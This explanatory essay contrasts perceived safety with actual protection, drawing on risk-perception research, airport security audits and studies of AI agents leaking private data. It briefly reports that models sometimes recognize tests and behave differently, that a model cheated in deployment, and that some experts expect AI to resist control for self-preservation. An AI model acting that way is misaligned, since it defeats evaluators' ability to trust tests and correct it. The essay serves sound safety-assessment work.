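# Perceived safety and actual protection in AI and other engineered systems

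## What it means to feel safe and to be protected

Perceived safety is how safe people believe or feel they are. Actual protection is how much the measures around them reduce the likelihood or severity of harm. The two usually agree. When they don't, people rely on systems that will fail them or refuse systems that would have helped them. This happens with aircraft and buildings as much as with artificial intelligence (AI).

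In *The Psychology of Security (Part 1)*, the computer security specialist Bruce Schneier (2008) described security as both a feeling and a reality, and wished for a separate word for each. He treats the reality as a matter of probabilities. Given a neighborhood's crime rate and a homeowner's door-locking habits, one can calculate the risk of burglary and how much an alarm would reduce it. The feeling is a psychological reaction to the risk and to the countermeasure, and it can differ considerably between two neighbors in the same situation.

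The political scientist Arnold Wolfers (1952), in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, had made much the same distinction for nations half a century earlier. He defined objective security as the absence of threats to what a nation already has, and subjective security as the absence of fear that someone will attack it. But he added that nobody can ever measure the chance of a future attack "objectively". When France asked for extra guarantees after the First World War, other members of the League of Nations wanted an objective assessment of the danger before they gave in to what might be French hysteria, but they had no way to make one. Wolfers did think that hindsight sometimes shows how far a nation's fear was out of proportion to the danger.

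So judgments of actual protection are usually estimates too. Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, goes further and calls risk a social construct rather than an objective truth that can be calculated. That seems too strong for a bolt that either holds or shears, but more accurate for an AI system whose users nobody can predict. Either way, an estimate has one advantage over a feeling, which is that other people can inspect its grounds and show that it is wrong.

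### Four combinations of feeling and fact

Schneier retells a story from the writer Steven Johnson, who was standing beside a large apartment window when a storm blew it in. The window would have killed Johnson if he had stood a foot to the side. He learned only afterwards that the installers had fitted it badly. Johnson had felt safe without being protected. People in that position remain exposed to the danger because they do not step away from the glass or call a repairer.

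The replacement window withstood dozens of storms in five years, with gusts about as strong as the one that broke the first, but the whistling of the wind still gave Johnson a rush of adrenaline. This fear does little harm to one nervous tenant, but travelers who drive because they fear airliners give up the faster trip for a more dangerous one. In 2008, Schneier put deaths at 40,000 a year on American roads and hundreds a year in air crashes worldwide. These totals don't account for how far people travel by each, so they illustrate the mismatch between fear and danger but don't measure it. Misplaced fear also wastes effort. A bulletproof vest works, but someone who wears one in a peaceful town spends money and puts up with discomfort for protection against almost nothing.

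In the hours after the attacks of September 11, 2001, people were right to feel endangered. Hijackers had just got past airport security, nobody knew the extent of the plot, and the authorities grounded every airplane in the United States. Schneier considers the grounding a reasonable trade-off for those hours but a far-fetched one as a permanent policy. People who rightly feel endangered bear the burden of their response, and they remain in danger until it takes effect.

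Everybody wants to feel safe and have good reason to. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robots, describes a well-built playground with no great heights to fall from, no hard ground or sharp edges, and warnings that parents should stay close. A parent there has good reason to relax on the bench. The safeguards cost money, however, and a child can still fall.

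The same parent would feel just as relaxed if the soft-looking ground were painted concrete. Schneier's *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security* (2008) says that someone who wants people to feel more secure can either make them more secure and hope they notice, or leave their security unchanged and hope they don't notice. Visible measures that achieve only the feeling are usually called security theater. People need words for the state of the ground itself to tell the soft playground from the painted one.

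### Hazard, failure, safeguard and residual risk

A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a flood, a software fault or an attacker. In ISO 12100, the international standard for machine safety, a hazardous situation arises when a person is exposed to a hazard, and harm is the injury or damage that may follow. On a playground, the height of a platform is the hazard, a child at its edge is the hazardous situation, and a broken arm is the harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) applies the ISO 12100 scheme to robots.

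A system fails when it can no longer do what it is meant to do, or cannot do it within specified limits. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, takes this definition from a software engineering standard and insists on separating failure from harm. Khlaaf's example is a self-driving car that has to get into the correct lane before a turn. A car that does so by cutting off another driver meets that requirement but endangers someone. Khlaaf therefore adds a safety requirement that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force any other road user traveling at a legal speed to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 meters per second squared.

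A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent a failure or limit its harm. An alarm with a dead battery is still a safeguard by this definition, so counting safeguards does not measure protection.

*Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines residual risk as "risk remaining after risk treatment", meaning after safeguards are applied. NIST, which is now revising the framework, wants providers to document this risk because it falls on end users and affected communities. It also warns that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

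European law attaches a duty to the same idea. Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 9*, the official text of that article of the EU's AI Act, providers of AI systems classed as high-risk must take measures that leave a residual risk "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall. The overall test matters because small risks add up. Twenty separate hazards that each carry a 1-in-1,000 chance of serious harm in a year might each be judged acceptable, but together they bring the chance to about 2 in 100. The paragraph does not specify who makes the judgement or how much risk is acceptable.

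### Accidents and attackers

Deliberate threats need different treatment from natural hazards. *The concept of security* (Baldwin, 1997) compares how states handle military attacks and earthquakes. They use deterrence to make an attack less likely, and they adopt building codes to reduce the damage from an earthquake, though the codes don't make one less likely. One can add that attackers, unlike earthquakes, respond to defenses by studying them and targeting the gaps.

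Suppose an AI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as email) discloses a confidential record in response to one phrasing in a million. Ordinary users will happen to use that phrasing about once in a million requests, so the company may see no disclosures in its logs for months. An attacker who finds the phrasing can use it every time, even though the agent itself is unchanged.

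Software is especially prone to a gap between perceived safety and actual protection. Khlaaf points out that hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, while software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause in the design and persist until someone changes it. A flaw in a program may cause no failure until certain conditions occur, and an attacker can create those conditions.

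This is why past frequencies are a weaker guide to attacks than to accidents. Insurers can still price burglary well enough, because many burglars try many houses and the totals are fairly steady. But Schneier asks how anyone would judge a new national antiterrorism system if there were no attacks before its introduction and none after. The record would be the same whether the system had stopped every plot or nobody had attacked. Wolfers's doubt about objective measurement applies fully here, but much less to the wear on a bearing.

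### From "it is safe" to a claim that someone can check

Baldwin treats security as a matter of degree, unlike General Jacob Devers, whom he quotes as saying, "If we are only half secure, we are not secure at all." By Devers's standard, no one has ever been secure. Baldwin asks how much security, for whom, for which of their values and against what threats, and adds questions about means, cost and time period for anyone comparing policies. His questions leave out confidence. Habli argues that freedom from unacceptable risk is rarely certain, so anyone who asserts it should also state a degree of confidence.

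For an engineered system, these questions reduce to the five below, with answers for an imaginary agent that handles a company's billing email.

| Question | A checkable answer |
|---|---|
| Safe against what? | Sending a confidential customer record to someone with no right to it, by mistake or because an outsider tricked the agent |
| For whom? | The customers whose records the agent can open |
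| In what use? | Replying to billing questions with the current version of the agent and its present email and database tools |
| How often may it fail? | At most once in 100,000 replies |
| How sure are we? | 95% confident, from tests on a random sample of real requests and a separate set of attacks |

People most often leave out the third row. Khlaaf calls it the operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. Khlaaf argues that general-purpose AI models, which their makers offer for almost any task, are impossible to assess until someone specifies the task.

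The last two rows are easy to confuse. The failure rate is a property of the agent, whereas confidence depends on the evidence about it. Ten tests without a failure justify much less confidence than ten thousand, even though the observed failure rate is zero in both cases.

### An agent that passes 10,000 tests

If the billing agent completes 10,000 tests without leaking a confidential record, its maker might claim that nobody saw a leak, that the agent passed the test suite, that it will not leak in use, or that it cannot leak. A customer who hears that nobody saw a leak may well believe that the agent cannot leak. Khlaaf warns that safety terms used without the rigor they imply can create a false sense of safety in this way.

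"Nobody saw a leak" is a claim about the past, and its value depends on where people looked. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) collected 4,979 runs of AI agents on tasks involving private data. In one healthcare system, a scheduling agent returned an appointment confirmation that leaked nothing, but it sent the patient's complete medical record to a second agent. When several agents worked together, the final output leaked private data in 27.2% of runs, while 68.9% of runs had a leak in at least one of the final output, the messages between agents or their shared memory. An auditor who read only final outputs would therefore have missed a leak in about 42% of runs. The study uses a strict standard, which counts it as a leak if one agent passes another data that the task does not need. It also tested old models such as GPT-4o, so the rates may not carry over to current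 agents, but reading only final outputs would miss leaks in the other channels whichever model is used. To support this first claim, the maker needs logs of every channel and a detector that has been shown to catch deliberately planted leaks.

"It passed the test suite" is a claim that compares what was observed with a standard. That standard has to be set before testing, and Article 9 of the AI Act calls for tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined in advance. The evidence for the claim is the written standard, the version of the agent tested, and the results of every run, including those that crashed. Because an agent that does no work leaks nothing, the results must also show that it did its job while it could access the confidential record. *AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested five agents on 389 tasks using working email, chat and calendar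 servers, and scored helpfulness as well as leaks.

To say that a system will not leak in use is to make a prediction, and test suites are often poor predictors. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) give three reasons from their work at OpenAI: the tests cover too few situations, testers choose prompts for their difficulty, and models sometimes recognize a test and behave differently. Results also depend on the test's format, and *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports differences of about 5 to 20 percentage points in measured safety between formats.

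Williams and colleagues tested a model under conditions closer to real use. They took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted the misbehavior. After release, they counted again in live traffic. They compared the method with a suite of deliberately difficult prompts where they could. In those cases, among misbehaviors whose rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time and the suite 54%, close to chance. Forecasts of the actual rates were mostly within a factor of two to five. The worst forecast underestimated the risk, putting one kind of cheating at 1.7 cases per 100,000 when the real rate was 35.2.

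The third claim about the billing agent therefore needs tests drawn from real billing email, with the agent's real tools and permissions, and a new count of failures after release. Even then, "will not" is too strong, because 10,000 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 3 in 10,000. If the sample contained no attackers, the prediction applies only to honest customers.

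Passing tests cannot show that the agent is unable to leak data, because the next input may be one that nobody tried. The evidence has to come from the system's design. If the company's software gives the agent only the record of the customer who wrote in, the agent has no other customer's record to send. Wang and Zhang cite three existing defenses. AirGapAgent withholds data this way. CaMeL and Progent refuse forbidden tool calls but do not inspect the contents of the calls they permit, so an allowed email could still carry the wrong attachment.

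Instructions to an agent are much weaker evidence of protection than a barrier. The tasks in AgentPrivArena deliberately mix private and relevant material, and with no defense the five agents leaked in 46.8% of them on average. A prompt telling the agents to respect privacy reduced this to 43.0%. Leaks fell much further, but still occurred in 17.8% of tasks, when a separate model checked each outgoing message and could blur or block details.

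Even the argument from design holds only if the software has identified the customer correctly and there is no second copy of the records in a folder that the agent can open. Anyone who claims that the agent cannot leak the records has to list such conditions and show how they checked each one.

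## Where the sense of safety comes from

Few people who deal with the billing agent will read a list of the conditions for its safety. Suppose a clerk trusts the agent because it has answered 100 emails without a mishap, and a customer distrusts it because of a news story about a leak at another company. Neither has measured how often it fails. Before trusting or dismissing their feelings, an assessor can ask what they have seen themselves, what they have heard and from whom, how often they think the agent leaks, and what would still bother them if it almost never did. The company can use its logs to correct a wrong belief about the number of leaks, but the logs don't address a customer's objection to having software read the bills at all.

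### Judging by what comes to mind

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. It usually works, because common events are easier to remember than rare ones, but *The Psychology of Security (Part 2)* (Schneier, 2008) describes an experiment in which it misled nearly 70% of people. Nearly twice as many English words have K as their third letter as start with K, but these people thought more start with K, because words are easier to search for by their first letter.

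People also tend to think a harm is more likely when they can picture it easily. In another experiment that Schneier describes, people imagined catching an invented disease. Those who imagined muscle aches and headaches thought they were more likely to catch it than people who had only read the description. Those who imagined a vague disorientation and an inflamed liver thought it less likely. This is a problem for anyone who assesses software, because a medical record passing from one agent to another behind a harmless appointment confirmation is harder to picture than a robot running amok.

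*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) compared people's judgments with American statistics for 41 causes of death. In one experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, judged which cause in each of 106 pairs kills more people, and how many times more. They generally picked the right one when it was at least twice as common as the other. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students knew that strokes killed more. On average, the students thought accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes.

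In a later experiment, 74 students estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause. They overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones. The researchers told one group, as a guide, that motor vehicle accidents caused 50,000 deaths a year. This group's typical estimates were 688 deaths from tornadoes and 2,138 from diabetes, when the actual figures were about 90 and 38,950. Another group, which was given the figure of 1,000 deaths by electrocution instead, made lower estimates for most causes, which suggests that the first number people hear can affect how dangerous they think something is.

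Lichtenstein and colleagues also went through 184 days of a local newspaper. It reported 9.6 times as many deaths from homicide as from suicide, although suicide was more common, and no deaths from diabetes or breast cancer. Many textbooks have since taught that people overestimate dramatic dangers because the media overreport them.

The finding that the media overreport dramatic deaths has held up better than the finding that people overestimate them. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalyzed the original data along with two later studies, of 45 people in Germany and 85 in Switzerland. Dramatic deaths got more than their share of media coverage in all three studies. But only the original American participants overrated dramatic causes relative to undramatic ones, and the pooled data favored "no difference" by about 7 to 1. In all three studies, people's judgments were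 predicted by how many deaths from each cause they could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances. Pachur compared rankings, so someone who put every cause in the right order would have counted as accurate even if their numbers were wildly wrong. The reanalysis therefore doesn't contradict the tendency to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones.

Schneier argues that people remember a story after they have forgotten where they heard it, but Pachur's results suggest that people can discount what they know only from the media, at least when they judge causes of death. So an assessor shouldn't assume that a frightened customer has watched too much news. But while most people know someone who has had a stroke, few know anyone whose records an AI agent has leaked. With so few cases among people they know, they may rely on the news or conclude that there is nothing to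 fear.

### What 100 uses can teach

The clerk may see no leaks even if the agent does leak records, though firsthand experience sounds like better evidence than a news story. If each reply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking a record, and clerks notice every leak, the chance of seeing none in 100 replies is 0.999^100, or about 90%.

If an agent leaks in one of every 1,000 replies and 1,000 clerks each send 100 replies, about 905 clerks will see no leak and, judging by experience alone, conclude that the agent doesn't leak. The other 95 will each see at least one, which suggests a rate at least ten times the true rate. The clerks could estimate the rate correctly by pooling their records, which would show about 100 leaks in 100,000 replies. A clerk would have to send 693 replies to have an even chance of seeing at least one leak.

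In 2004 the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared people who read the odds of two gambles with people who learned about the gambles by sampling outcomes on a computer. Those who read the odds tended to choose as if the rare outcome were more likely than it was, while those who sampled tended to choose as if it were less likely. Much of the difference arises because people who stop after a few samples often never see the rare outcome. A 2018 meta-analysis by Dirk Wulff and colleagues found that small samples were the largest cause, but that some of the difference remained without them.

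The clerk and the customer can therefore misjudge the same agent in opposite directions. Reading that the agent leaks once in 1,000 replies might not correct the clerk's judgment, because people tend to give too much weight to rare failures they read about.

Asking other people about their experience helps. If 20 clerks with 100 replies each share what they have seen, there is an 86% chance that at least one of them has seen a leak. Pachur's finding about family and friends is therefore somewhat reassuring, because a circle of acquaintances is a larger sample than one person. The sample is still far too small to reliably reveal a failure that happens once in a million uses, and it helps only if people talk about their failures. When a user reports that nothing has ever gone wrong, an assessor should ask how many uses that covers and whether the user would have known about a failure.

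### Consent, control and dread

A clerk can switch off an AI agent that the customer never chose to deal with. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr used accident records to estimate how much choice affects the risk people accept. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with the yearly benefit per person, and suggested that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also suggested that acceptable risk rises with about the third power of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would justify about eight times the risk.

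The evidence for the often-quoted factor of 1,000 is thin. In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) fitted curves to Starr's data and found that risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit for voluntary activities and about the sixth power for involuntary ones. The two curves cross, so no single ratio separates them. The involuntary group consisted of motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had chosen the position of natural hazards arbitrarily because they have no benefit. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but Otway and Cohen showed that another defensible method gives about $100.

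They agreed that choice and personal control affect which risks people accept. Their deeper objection was that accident records measure the risks people ran, not how large people thought those risks were.

In 1978, psychologists in Oregon, including several from the study of causes of death, asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The members considered most of the current risks too high, which counts against Starr's assumption that people find the risks they have put up with acceptable. But when the members set acceptable levels themselves, they allowed more risk where they saw more benefit.

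*Rating the Risks*, a paper from the same group, compares how League members, students, members of a business and professional club, and experts on risk rated the riskiness of 30 items. Each person gave the least risky item a 10 and scaled the others from there, so a 200 meant 20 times as risky. League members and students put nuclear power first, the club members put it eighth, and the experts thought it much less risky. Everyone also rated the items on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, and whether it kills many people at once. They put nuclear power at or near the worst end of every scale. They rated X-rays, which also involve radiation, as more voluntary, more familiar and less dreadful.

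Many of the nine characteristics overlap. For example, if people considered a risk voluntary, they usually also considered it well known and controllable. The researchers used factor analysis to reduce the nine to a smaller number. They averaged the ratings within each group of people, which gave each hazard one average per characteristic, and calculated how closely each pair of characteristics rose and fell together across the 30 hazards. Factor analysis then finds the weighted sum of the nine characteristics that captures as much of the variation between hazards as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

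A few scores can summarize many characteristics when those characteristics are correlated. For example, if two characteristics have a correlation of 0.8, a single combined score captures 90% of their variation. Two scores were enough to summarize the nine characteristics. The researchers then rotated the two axes so that each characteristic was associated mainly with one of them.

Slovic (1987), in *Perception of risk*, interpreted two factors in people's ratings of hazards as dread and unknown risk. Hazards score high on dread when they seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly, and high on unknown risk when they seem new, invisible, delayed in their effects or poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scores high on both.

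A feeling of control needs its own check, because control sometimes does protect people. A driver can slow down in the rain, which a passenger in a driverless car may be unable to do, but neither can stop a truck from running a red light. A clerk who reads every reply from an AI agent before it goes out can catch a wrong attachment, but not a record that the agent has already passed to another program. An assessor can ask exactly what the person would do to prevent a given failure, and whether they would have time.

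### What the two factors leave out

Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, reanalyzed a larger set of the Oregon data, in which 175 people had rated 90 hazards on 18 characteristics. They kept 84 of the hazards, dropping items such as warfare, and used regression to estimate the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. Voluntariness and newness had almost no effect on dread or perceived risk. Gregory and Mendelsohn suggest that voluntariness may stand in for something else, such as fairness or personal benefit. The customer who complains that they never chose the billing agent may mainly object that the company saves money while customers bear the risk. If so, an opt-out button would not address the complaint unless it came with a share of the savings.

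Researchers found that people gave higher risk ratings to things they expected to kill more people, but did not dread those things more. A company that halves its failure rate may therefore leave its customers just as uneasy as before.

Factor analyses of how people rate hazards don't always produce two factors. Gregory and Mendelsohn got four in theirs. The result depends on which hazards and characteristics the researchers include. The original questionnaires had no questions about trust or blame, for example, so neither could emerge as a factor. A map of average ratings also shows only how a group sees hazards as differing from one another, and it can conceal large disagreements within the group.

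People also rated things as less risky the more pleasure or economic gain they saw in them. Gregory and Mendelsohn interpreted these ratings as net judgments of harm minus benefit. Psychologists have another explanation, the affect heuristic, in which people base their judgments of both risk and benefit on a general feeling of liking or disliking. Average ratings are consistent with both explanations, and under either one, a clerk who loves having an empty inbox may call the agent safe for that reason. One way to check is to ask the clerk whether the agent would seem riskier if it saved less time. If it would, the clerk's confidence comes partly from the empty inbox.

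### Do the public or the experts misjudge risk?

Risks that experts consider minor often cause strong public concern. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) calls this one of the most perplexing problems in risk analysis. *Rating the Risks* offers a partial explanation. The experts' ratings followed yearly deaths so closely that they seemed to treat risk and yearly deaths as the same thing. Their ratings were unrelated to any of the nine risk characteristics studied, which included dread and deadliness. The public's ratings followed yearly deaths only moderately and depended heavily on those two characteristics.

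There is good evidence that part of this gap is error. Almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths. An official American study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2 million to 1 against it in any year with 100 reactors running. The comparison is a bit unfair to the public, because "prompt" excludes later deaths from cancer and the official figure was a calculation about something nobody had seen. People also don't easily correct such errors. Lichtenstein and colleagues told participants about the likely sources of bias and asked them to correct for it, but the participants could not.

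Errors of this kind can do harm if governments act on them. Linnerooth-Bayer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, asks whether officials overreact to unlikely but conspicuous dangers such as nuclear accidents and do too little about voluntary risks. Money spent on a dreaded hazard is no longer available for a less dramatic one, and people die whom it would have saved.

But a death toll leaves out other harms, and it doesn't show who bears the risk and who benefits. Suppose that falls kill 100 people a year in some region, one at a time, and that a dam there will burst once a century on average and drown a town of 10,000. Both hazards kill an average of 100 people a year. Someone who understands this might still pay more to prevent the flood, because it would also destroy a community and leave nobody to rebuild it. If the dam supplies electricity only to a city upstream, the townspeople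 can accept the engineers' figures and still object that they bear the risk for someone else's benefit and that nobody asked them. An expert who ranks hazards by deaths alone is also making a value judgment, that the loss of a community and the townspeople's objections don't count.

The dispute is easier to resolve once someone separates disagreement about the forecast from other objections. Whether a reactor accident would kill 3,000 people or 100,000 is a factual question. Someone who opposes a reactor only because they believe the higher figure has reason to reconsider if it is wrong, but someone who opposes it because the government imposed it on the town does not. Many people object for both reasons, so an assessor should ask what would change their minds.

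### Surveys about AI

AI has several of the features that made nuclear power frightening. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) write in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* that most people see it as new and hard to control. They analyzed answers from 5,255 American adults in a national Pew Research Center survey, using a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers. The researchers named the four resulting groups Concerned Pragmatists (43% of adults), Extreme Alarm (29%), Moderate Skeptics (about 18%) and the AI Ambivalent (11%).

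The more worried a group was about AI, the more serious it considered local driving hazards such as speeding and drunk driving. AI has nothing to do with drunk driving, so worry about AI may partly reflect a general outlook on danger, which is how Rafe and colleagues interpret the result. The pattern could also arise because some people tick the strongest answer to every question or live near worse roads.

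Opinions on whether AI drives better or worse than people were an exception to the pattern, following trust more than the level of concern. That makes sense, since passengers can't inspect the machine and have to rely on whoever built and runs it. In the earlier research that Rafe and colleagues review, people's fears about driverless cars include losing control, not understanding how the software decides, and not knowing who would be accountable. Only a crash record can show how often the cars crash, but even a perfect record would not establish who is liable if a pedestrian is injured. An assessor needs to know whether trust rests on an operator's history of reporting its failures or only on a familiar logo.

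Experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites one AI researcher who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, and another who considers it effectively zero. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. Some see AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and others expect it to become an agent that resists control. The least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Of the experts surveyed, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems will pursue common sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals.

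Field concludes that better explanations of these ideas should come first. That may be right, but worry about AI could also lead people to read about its dangers, rather than the reading causing the worry. Safety researchers also made up only about 9% of the sample, and most of them came through a single fellowship program.

Survey answers on this subject depend a good deal on how the question is worded. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least one in five must have agreed with both. Journalists could accurately report either figure alone and leave readers with opposite impressions.

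Survey results also depend on who replies. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 of them, about 10%, responded. If 77% of those 111 agreed that researchers should be concerned, that is about 85 people. The share of everyone contacted who agree could be anywhere from 8% to 98%, depending on the views of the 979 who didn't answer. The true share is surely less extreme than either limit, but we can't work it out from the replies alone. The Pew sample represents American adults far better, so it is a better measure of what they believe.

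Even a survey with a perfectly representative sample would measure only what people believe about safety. If a software update doubled the crash rate of every driverless car tonight, a survey tomorrow morning would give the same results as one today, because respondents would not yet know about the change.

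## Testing whether a safeguard works

An assessor has to examine the safeguard itself to find out whether people are right to feel protected. It helps to first name the failure the safeguard should stop and work out what would look different if it did nothing. Some safeguards fail at this step, before anyone has tested them. Next, people who gain from finding the safeguard broken try to break it. The assessor then checks that it is switched on everywhere it is needed, and finally weighs its drawbacks, including any danger it moves somewhere else.

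### Naming the failure

In 2007 Kip Hawley, head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens American air passengers, ended a two-year ban on carrying cigarette lighters aboard. The ban was a response to a failed attempt to blow up an airliner with a shoe bomb. Hawley called it "security theater" because a terrorist could ignite a bomb with small batteries instead. *Everything We Know About Security Is Wrong* (2007), an article about Schneier, adds that matches would also work. The ban made it harder to light a bomb with a lighter, but travelers feared bombs however they were lit. An assessor should name the harm itself, not just one way of causing it.

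Sometimes nobody can name a failure that the safeguard would prevent. Schneier's example, quoted in Mother Jones, is the photo ID check in office buildings. The guard learns that a visitor has an ID card, but most burglars have one too, so the check doesn't distinguish them from other visitors.

Guidance that Bill Burr wrote for NIST in 2003 led many organizations to require passwords that mixed letters, digits and symbols, and to make people change them every few months. Allowing any character on the keyboard, instead of only lower-case letters, makes about 29,000 times as many eight-character passwords possible. But the rules need to stop attackers from guessing the passwords people actually choose, and people asked for a capital, a digit and a symbol tend to choose something like "Password1!".

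In 2010 Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter studied more than 7,700 old university accounts whose owners had been required to change their passwords regularly. For 17% of the accounts, an attacker who knew an earlier password could guess a later one within about five tries, because people made small, predictable changes. In 2017 NIST advised against requiring regular changes or a mix of character types, and its 2025 guidelines prohibit both requirements. The guidelines still require a change when there is evidence that someone has stolen the password.

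### What would look different if it did nothing?

The ADE 651 was a handle with a swinging antenna. James McCormick, a British businessman, sold it to Iraq and other countries as a bomb detector, for up to tens of thousands of dollars each. It had no battery and no working electronics. The antenna swung when the operator's hand tilted slightly, which could happen without the operator realizing it.

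Guards' everyday experience seemed to confirm that the detector worked. If one car in 100,000 carries a bomb, a detector that never reacts gives the right answer for the other 99,999. The device also seemed to work in demonstrations. In 2009 an Iraqi general put a grenade and a pistol in plain view and invited a *New York Times* reporter to find them with it. The antenna didn't respond for the reporter, but it pointed to the weapons for a policeman, and the general concluded that the reporter needed more training. But the policeman could see the weapons, so the antenna would have pointed to them even if the device did nothing.

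A fair test hides the answer from the operator. Thai officials tested a similar device, the GT200, this way in 2010 by hiding explosives in one of four boxes. Operators picked the right box in 4 of 20 trials, when guessing would average 5. A Cambridge researcher working with the BBC examined one of the cards that supposedly tuned the ADE 651 to explosives and found only a shop anti-theft tag. A British court convicted McCormick of fraud in 2013, but Iraqi police kept using the device until 2016, when the prime minister withdrew it after a bombing in Baghdad killed more than 300 people.

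The best way to test a safeguard is often to compare people who have it with people who don't. Many employers run "phishing training", in which they send staff imitation scam emails and give a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Grant Ho, Ariana Mirian and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 19,500 employees of the University of California San Diego's health system. They randomly assigned people to different kinds of training or to none, and sent everyone ten imitation scams over eight months. The rate at which trained employees fell for the scams was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the rate for untrained employees. The researchers also found no evidence that people who had recently completed the yearly security course clicked less.

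Employers believe in the training partly because they can count completed courses and watch click rates fall. Click rates also depend on which email is sent. In this trial, 1.8% of recipients fell for an email about updating a password, while 30.8% fell for one about vacation policy. A security team that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June would see failures drop by 94% even if the training had no effect. A randomized trial avoids this mistake because the untrained group gets the same emails and shows the same drop. Most people who received a lesson spent a minute or less on it. Those who finished an interactive lesson clicked 19% less often afterwards, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

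### Asking someone to break it

Airport screening looks effective because screeners take more than 6,000 guns a year from American passengers, many of whom say they forgot they were carrying one. But this total leaves out the guns that screeners miss, and a forgotten pistol in a handbag is easier to spot than a bomb that someone has carefully hidden.

In 2015, auditors for the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes TSA, tried to smuggle weapons and fake explosives through airport checkpoints. They succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts, according to Zenko's *How Not to Red Team*, and the public found out only because someone leaked the result to ABC News.

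TSA officials had defended earlier failures by pointing to the skill of the testers. Good Morning America reports that in 2013 John Pistole, then head of the agency, described its own testers as "super terrorists" who knew its procedures exactly. A 96% failure rate would be less worrying if only such people could produce it, but Inspector General John Roth told Congress that the 2015 auditors had no specialized background or training. Roth also told senators about tests at eight airports, and 50SKYSHADES quotes him as saying, "We found layers of security simply missing." The results did not surprise TSA, whose own covert tests had produced similar ones, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*.

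Auditors tried again in 2017. International Airport Review's *'Disturbing' TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* relays an estimate from ABC's unnamed source that about 80% of attempts succeeded. That may be an improvement, but outsiders can't tell without knowing how many attempts there were or how hard they were. TSA also has to fix the weaknesses that testing finds, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that TSA had set no time frames for dealing with those found in its own covert tests (GAO, 2019).

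No failure rate is public for the latest known tests. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that investigators raised serious concerns and asked whether the scanners could detect enough to justify a 2025 decision to let passengers keep their shoes on. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, testified that the department had carried out all the recommendations. Inspector General Joseph Cuffari disputed this in a March 2026 memo. According to The Daily Beast, officials had classified the findings so highly that TSA's own leaders couldn't see them. Roth had considered it justified to classify test results at a lower level, and publishing them could certainly help attackers, but the people responsible for fixing a weakness need to know about it.

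These tests measure how often a checkpoint stops people who try to get through, but not how many people never try because they expect to be caught. Checkpoints may deter some attackers this way, but that depends on attackers believing that the checkpoints work, and a leaked 96% failure rate gives them less reason to believe it.

### Is it switched on everywhere?

Suppose a company installs a filter that stops 80% of the bad cases it examines. It covers the routes by which 60% of bad cases arrive, and it runs 90% of the time. Of 1,000 bad cases, 600 take a covered route, 540 of those arrive while the filter is running, and the filter stops 432. It therefore stops about 43% of all bad cases (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9). The other 568 get through, nearly three times the 200 that someone would expect from the 80% figure alone.

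Improving the filter to catch 95% of what it examines would raise the total to 51%, while extending the original filter to every route would raise it to 72%. Yet people usually advertise and work to improve the 80% catch rate, perhaps because they can measure it in a laboratory.

The multiplication is accurate only if the 60% is a share of the bad cases, not of the routes. A filter on six routes out of ten might cover only 30% of bad cases, and would then stop about 22% of them. The filter can also fail when it is most needed. If it crashes under heavy traffic, and half of the bad cases arrive during crashes, it stops 24%. Attackers who know which route is uncovered can all use it, and then the filter stops none of them.

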